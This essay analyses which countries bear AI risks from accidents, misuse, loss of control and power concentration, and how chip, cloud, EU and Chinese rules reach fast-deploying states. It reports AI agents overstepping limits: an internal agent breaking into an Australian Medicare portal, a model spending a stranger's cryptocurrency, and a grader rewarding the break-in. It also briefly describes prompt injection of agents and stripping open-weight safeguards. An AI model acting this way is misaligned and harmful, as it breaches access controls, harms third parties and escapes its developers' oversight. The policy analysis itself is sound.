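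Across industry as a whole the effect is smaller. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most, but in the average industry those costs explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade. Levinson later found that American manufacturing cut its pollution mostly through cleaner technology, and that moving dirty industries abroad played at most a minor role. Pollution control is a small part of most factories' costs, and many of the dirtiest plants, such as cement works, are expensive to move.

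Software agents, like ships, can move to another country more easily than cement works can. A firm that faces strict rules at home could run its agents from a data centre abroad at little extra cost and sell the results to customers everywhere. Driverless taxis and prescribing systems are harder to move because they serve passengers or patients in a particular place. Lax rules may attract the company, as Arizona attracted Uber, but German rules still apply to patients in Germany, where a pharmacy won't fill a prescription from a machine in Utah.

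### Accidents

Fast countries should have more AI accidents in total, because they use AI more and use earlier versions. The number of accidents per use depends on the regulator, and a country can have both a strong regulator and weak professions. Singapore changed its road law in 2017 to let the government set conditions for every driverless trial, and it has had an AI safety institute since 2024. Utah overruled its doctors on prescription renewals but still made doctors check the early ones.

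Incumbents are a poor safeguard against risky uses of AI because they oppose what threatens their income, as American dockworkers did with automated terminals. No profession stood to lose much from AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends, and they spread almost unopposed. Bengio and colleagues report that these apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. A country with powerful doctors and drivers can be slow to adopt the safer uses of AI and still have no defence against riskier ones that threaten no profession's income.

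The harm per use may be higher in countries that deploy AI slowly. AI systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and where doctors are scarce, patients may follow a chatbot's advice that nobody has checked. If licensed services spread informally in poor countries, as forecast, they will cause accidents there that no official counts. Recorded accidents will therefore probably be concentrated in the Gulf, Singapore and some American states, especially in the first few years, partly because those places keep better records.

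### Misuse

Criminals can use AI models from other countries and target victims abroad. Open-weight models make this easier. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall these models after release, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily and run them without company monitoring.

Online fraud shows where the riskiest uses of AI are likely to be based and where their victims are likely to live. The UN's human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal groups were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Neither country is a leader in AI use, but weak policing made both attractive to these groups. The victims were wherever people had savings and a phone. Singapore's police recorded at least S$1.1 billion in scam losses in 2024. Rich, well-connected countries are attractive targets whether or not their own firms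 have deployed much AI.

Deploying AI agents does add a risk, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may obey them. The more agents a country's firms trust with payments and records, the more an attacker can steal this way. Countries that deploy quickly will therefore see new kinds of attack earlier, but most of the attackers will be in other countries, and hospitals and banks in slower countries will remain easy targets.

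### Loss of control

The most capable AI systems are the most likely to escape control, and the companies that build them use them internally first. Most of those companies are American.

The best evidence on what happens there comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an American group that tests AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed,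 apart from one jump. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Nobody inside these companies resists automation as the dockworkers do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leadership estimates that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the company's code, and one employee hadn't written any for about five months. The programmers whose work is disappearing are also introducing the technology, and many own shares that gain from it. This is the clearest case of incumbents adopting the technology themselves, and it avoids the delay that opponents cause elsewhere.

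Heavy use of AI inside a company doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Smaller failures have already happened, mostly at the development stage. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI system that graded the task marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded the break-in. In another, a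 model under test spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The six cases in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) all arose in training or evaluation and involved unreleased models.

Counts like these are weak evidence of which country has the most incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A developer in China or France that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents.

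The victims of an AI system's actions can be far from its developer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later.

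OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Nobody in Australia had deployed this agent, so neither deployment rules there nor a stronger medical profession would have made a difference. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the breach exposed gaps in Australia's defences, so better computer security would have helped. A swarm of OpenAI's agents also targeted a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. That decision, made in California,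 probably protects Australians from such accidents more than any Australian licensing rule would.

For the next few years, the risk of losing control of AI is concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. The United States also deploys AI quickly, but its risk is highest because it has the developers and the chips. Singapore and the UAE mostly receive the models later, after some testing. Their risk would rise if they hosted the newest systems, which the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would make possible, or if they let agents hold money and run infrastructure with little supervision.

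### Concentration of power

Companies gain power from AI where they build it. If a developer keeps its best model to itself for three months while its models improve at twice the old pace, outsiders are behind by what used to be six months of progress. That advantage goes to a few firms, mainly American ones, however quickly other countries adopt their products.

Governments gain power by deploying AI. A ruler who wants to jail opponents or cancel an election needs the cooperation of thousands of clerks, police officers and soldiers. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. State employees are also incumbents, since software that processes files or watches cameras threatens their jobs. A government that can replace them with AI without resistance also removes people who might have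 refused an order.

Incumbents reduce the other risks only by accident. Their resistance directly protects against this one, so this is the risk most likely to gather where incumbents in government have little influence. Abu Dhabi's plan to automate its government is an early example.

The main objection is that power in such states is already concentrated. AI would make their rulers harder to remove, which is a loss for the people living there, but a democracy has more to lose. An elected government with a large majority could automate its tax office, police and prosecutors within a few years, and the next government would inherit those systems. The European right to a human decision in important cases slows this down, and the United States has no general equivalent. There is still no well-documented case of a government using AI to do without officials who had refused an order, so the forecast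 rests on the argument and on older examples like the one from 1991.

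## How could rules reach the countries that deploy AI fastest?

A clinic in Abu Dhabi may treat patients using a model that one Californian company trained and chips that another designed. The UAE can change its licensing rules by decree, but it can't quickly replace these suppliers. Governments elsewhere can therefore influence how a fast country uses AI by regulating its suppliers. They can also put pressure on the country through trade and finance, or help its own regulators.

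### Developers' home laws and contracts

A rule on the company that builds a model affects every country that buys the model. Since January 2026 a Californian law has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Singapore gets the same models as California, so it shares the benefit of any extra testing. But the law doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a prescribing error in Dubai. Incident reports also go only to Californian officials, so the law gives a government in Australia's position no right to an early warning.

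AI companies' contracts cover more ordinary uses. Since October 2025, OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers to give people tailored medical or legal advice without involving a licensed professional. A Gulf clinic that let OpenAI's model prescribe drugs on its own would break its contract, even if the health authority had exempted the clinic from licensing rules. The term has much the same effect as US laws that reserve such work for licensed professionals, although OpenAI can waive it for a customer.

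Developers enforce their contracts by closing accounts, which works because every request passes through their servers. They can also refuse whole groups of customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by Chinese firms.

Developers' terms are a weak control because a developer loses money by enforcing them, and a large customer can retaliate. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX owns a stake in OpenAI, so the UAE also has some leverage over a developer. Voluntary promises add little. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the September accord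 as only "morally binding".

### Cloud providers

A company that rents out computing power knows who is paying and how many chips each customer uses, whichever model the customer runs.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some cloud and AI services after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft learned of the project from the newspaper because cloud companies promise not to read their customers' files. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data elsewhere within days of the first report.

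In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but two years later it had not finalised the rule. Even if finalised, the rule would flag people training dangerous models rather than a tax office running thousands of agents on an existing one. A country that builds its own data centres can also avoid the rule by not using American cloud companies, though it still needs chips.

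### Chip exports

The United States decides who may buy the most advanced Nvidia chips. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 of them to G42, an Abu Dhabi company, on conditions about security and reporting. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, under 2 per cent of the five gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE will therefore need American approval many more times. Washington could make those approvals depend on how the UAE uses AI, but its main aim so far has been to keep the chips away from China.

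Even that aim is hard to achieve. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Huang called the supply chain "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build and sell the machines. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after it blocked some inspections of shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

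Huang (2026) described new software to help detect smuggling in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, includes how many chips reached China among the unanswered questions. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies can rent restricted chips remotely instead of smuggling them, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Congress is considering further controls.

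Smuggling undermines chip controls on China more than it would undermine conditions on the UAE. A Chinese laboratory gains from every few thousand chips it can get. The UAE wants to build one of the world's largest data centres in the open, which it can't do with smuggled chips.

### Conditions for selling to Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce results that people use there. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks and report incidents. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to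 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

A company in Dubai that used agents to assess German loan applications would therefore have to follow the rules on high-risk uses once those rules take effect. A Dubai hospital treating local patients would not have to, so the Act can affect it only if developers apply European rules to the models they sell everywhere.

The EU's 2018 privacy law suggests that firms sometimes apply one region's rules elsewhere. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Christian Peukert and colleagues found that websites the law didn't cover also reduced their links to outside technology companies, many of which track visitors. But Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, which put them outside the law's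 coverage. Firms can also withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its newest image-reading models out of the EU.

Cost probably explains much of the difference. If a developer has already paid $10 million for a safety test, it saves nothing by selling an untested version in Dubai. But if a human check costs $5 per prescription, a company that writes 10 million prescriptions a year in countries that don't require the check saves $50 million a year by skipping it there. European rules on testing models should therefore spread to countries that deploy AI fast, while rules that require a person to approve each decision mostly won't.

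### China's draft export controls

If American suppliers refuse a country, it will probably turn to Chinese ones. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover installing restricted models on servers abroad, but not using them through an app, a website or a programming interface. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, before any final rule.

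According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. It also restricts agents that can break a job into 20 or more steps with a set accuracy. It would impose an outright ban on models trained on China's most sensitive data and on high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work.

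China can also reach companies that move abroad. The Chinese start-up behind the agent Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026, and 荣 reports that Manus abandoned it in August.

These powers could slow a foreign government that wants to run China's best unpublished models on its own machines, but they are unlikely to protect that country's patients or citizens. Beijing wants to keep valuable technology and prevent some kinds of misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software, and how a foreign clinic uses a chatbot affects neither aim.

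### Open-weight models

The largest gap in what outsiders can do is that none of these rules can withdraw a model whose weights are already public. People who run the model themselves have no account to close, and the licence on DeepSeek's models allows almost any use. China's draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not cover DeepSeek's V4-Pro, even though 荣 says that model ranks among the world's ten best.

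Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the AI market by country in late 2025:

| | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |

It also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek's share was highest where American companies offer no service or face restrictions, so refusing to serve a country mostly changes which model people there use. However, the figures combine use of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which the company could switch off, with use by organisations that run the weights themselves, which nobody can cut off. Most people probably use the chatbot, but the figures don't show how many organisations run the weights.

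Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, the two leading countries in AI use, already have alternatives to American services. Singapore's national AI programme based a 2025 model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A research institute in Abu Dhabi publishes its own open-weight models, called Falcon.

Running a large open-weight model still takes hardware. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte each. That fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, so a ministry or a hospital group could afford one. Serving a whole population takes thousands of chips, and at that scale rules on chips and cloud companies matter again.

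The best time to regulate an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. The EU's testing duties for the most capable models apply to open ones too. China's draft promises simplified licences for exports of open-source technology, which suggests future releases may need a licence. In July 2026 the consultancy Trivium China wrote that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad, while Washington was moving to limit their spread into the United States.

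### The deploying country's own regulator

A country's own law applies to every model its hospitals and companies use, including open-weight ones. For example, a health authority can close a clinic that misuses a DeepSeek model, and it doesn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to do so. The countries deploying AI fastest already have such laws. The UAE lets companies test products in controlled trials, and in July 2026 China introduced separate rules on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI, according to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*.

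Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in November 2026 that governments should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados alone is too small a market to insist on this, but a group of Caribbean or African governments buying together might succeed.

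National law does the least to limit the concentration of power, because a government that automates its police and courts won't use its own regulator to stop itself. Outside suppliers could refuse to help, but a government that can run an open-weight model doesn't need them.

### International agreement

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He proposed shared approaches to testing and help for countries that can't afford it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

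The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is further along, but smaller. Signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the text sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government had signed.

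Most of the companies that build the strongest models are American, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An agreement without both countries therefore can't set rules for most suppliers. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. These could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither government has agreed to limit what its companies sell abroad.

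Countries that deploy AI fast also give up little by signing. In November, the UAE joined a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). A government that already wants to protect children gives up nothing by signing, but it would give up much more by promising to keep human officials in its police force.

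### Ports, airlines and banks

Outsiders have changed other countries' safety rules before, usually by controlling something those countries needed.

In shipping, for example, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones. They rate each flag by its ships' record, inspect ships under badly rated flags more often and can ban ships they have repeatedly detained. The share of inspections that ended in detention fell from about 9.5 per cent in 2000 to about 3.3 per cent in 2010. In a study of ships inspected in Sweden, inspectors found about 60 per cent fewer faults on the next visit. The inspections are probably one reason ships under open registers became about as safe as others.

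AI developers that want European customers have to accept testing there, much as shipowners have to accept inspection to deliver cargo to Rotterdam. That testing also protects buyers of the same model elsewhere. But a system that serves only patients in the Gulf never has to go through it.

Aviation offers a way to judge a country's regulator instead of its products. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, the US Federal Aviation Administration began to assess whether other countries' aviation authorities met international standards. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can't add routes to the United States. India failed in January 2014, when its airlines wanted to expand there. It hired dozens of inspectors and passed again in April 2015. Thailand failed in December 2015, weeks after Thai Airways ended its last American route, and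 didn't pass until April 2025. The pandemic explains some of that delay, but Thailand also had much less to lose than India.

The closest equivalent for AI is American chip licences. Washington could license more chips to countries whose AI regulators meet a standard. The UAE, which needs millions of chips for its campus, would be in India's position, and a country that rents small amounts of computing would be in Thailand's. But nobody has agreed what a competent AI regulator must be able to do, whereas aviation inspectors use rules that governments had agreed through a UN agency decades earlier. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres, in a speech to the Security Council, called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and said aviation had earned trust by holding its makers to account.

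The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. It can't fine anyone, but banks abroad treat customers in listed countries as riskier. An IMF study estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average after a country is put on the "grey list", though inflows to some of these countries might have fallen anyway. The UAE went on the grey list in March 2022, increased its investigations and penalties, and came off in February 2024. So outside pressure quickly changed regulation in the country that now uses AI most.

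The share of standards that countries met on paper rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but the task force found enforcement much weaker. A country can satisfy much of the checklist by passing laws, whether or not it enforces them. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the blacklist for years, since both were already largely cut off from foreign banks, so blacklisting added little pressure.

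Insurers and cloud companies could take on the banks' role for AI by charging more in countries with poor oversight, but they have little reason to do so yet. Banks take the lists seriously because American regulators have fined them billions of dollars for dealing with the wrong customers. No cloud company has paid a comparable fine for what a foreign customer did with AI.

### Would outside rules be fair?

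Rules written by rich countries could deny poorer ones the benefits of AI and protect professions in rich countries. If countries with powerful banks had written a worldwide rule on mobile money in 2007, when a phone company launched M-Pesa in Kenya, they would probably have reserved the business for banks.

A requirement that a doctor approve every AI decision shows how the same rule can have opposite effects. Suppose that serious harm comes to 1 patient in 1,000 who sees a doctor, 4 in 1,000 who use AI alone and 20 in 1,000 who get no care:

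| Harmed per 1,000 patients | Doctor must approve | AI may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country where everyone can see a doctor, but all would switch to AI | 1 | 4 |
| Poor country where 100 can see a doctor and still would | 18 | 4 |

The rule prevents 3 harms in the rich country and causes about 14 in the poor one. These figures are invented, and AI might perform much worse than assumed here in a language it handles badly. But when the alternative is no care, a rule that makes sense in Berlin can cause deaths in a Rwandan village.

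Commercial motives make poorer countries more suspicious. Huang told senators that America benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and a licence that Washington presents as a safety measure can also win Nvidia a sale.

One reply is that outside rules needn't cover harms that stay within a country. If Rwanda accepts more risk from AI prescribing because it has few doctors, Rwandans bear the risk and get the benefit. But when a model helps criminals hack hospitals abroad, the victims get nothing in return. Outside rules are easiest to defend when they address harm that crosses borders and apply to the developer, which can pay for testing far more easily than a clinic can.

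Many governments of poorer countries also want more protection. Mottley, for example, has demanded an off switch. According to allAfrica, AI models still handle African languages and Caribbean creoles badly. Tests in these languages would help the people who rely on AI most, without benefiting any profession in rich countries. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a fund to help countries build such capacity, and participants at the Barbados summit suggested regional pools of chips for poorer countries.

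The replies don't fully answer the charge that rules protect incumbents. It is useful to check whether a good product could ever satisfy the rule, as with Illinois's ban on AI therapy. Outsiders who insist that a licensed doctor sign every diagnosis should have to show why testing the AI's diagnoses isn't enough.

### Which rules reach which countries

The table shows how strongly each rule could affect deployment in each type of country. It assumes the country uses models its suppliers can still withdraw. For open-weight models that are already public, only national law works fully, while rules on chips and cloud companies limit the scale of deployment.

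| | UAE and Singapore | United States | China | Rich countries with strong professions | Poor countries with few professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home law and contracts | Strong | Strong | Strong under Chinese law, weak under American | Strong, but domestic rules are often stricter | Strong |
| Cloud providers | Strong, weaker once the UAE's campus opens | Strong | Weak from abroad | Strong | Strong |
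| American chip licences | Strong, especially on the UAE | None | Strong but leaky | Weak, since most are allies | Weak, since they buy few chips |
| EU market conditions | Testing of models only | Testing of models only | Only for companies that export to the EU | Direct in the EU, testing only elsewhere | Testing of models only |
| China's export controls | Moderate for unpublished models they host | Weak | Direct on companies, little on use at home | Weak | Moderate for unpublished models they host |
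| National law | Strong on companies, weak on the state | Varies by state | Strong on companies, weak on the state | Strong | Weak, since there are few inspectors |
| Current international agreements | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate, since some have signed | Weak, with a promise of help |
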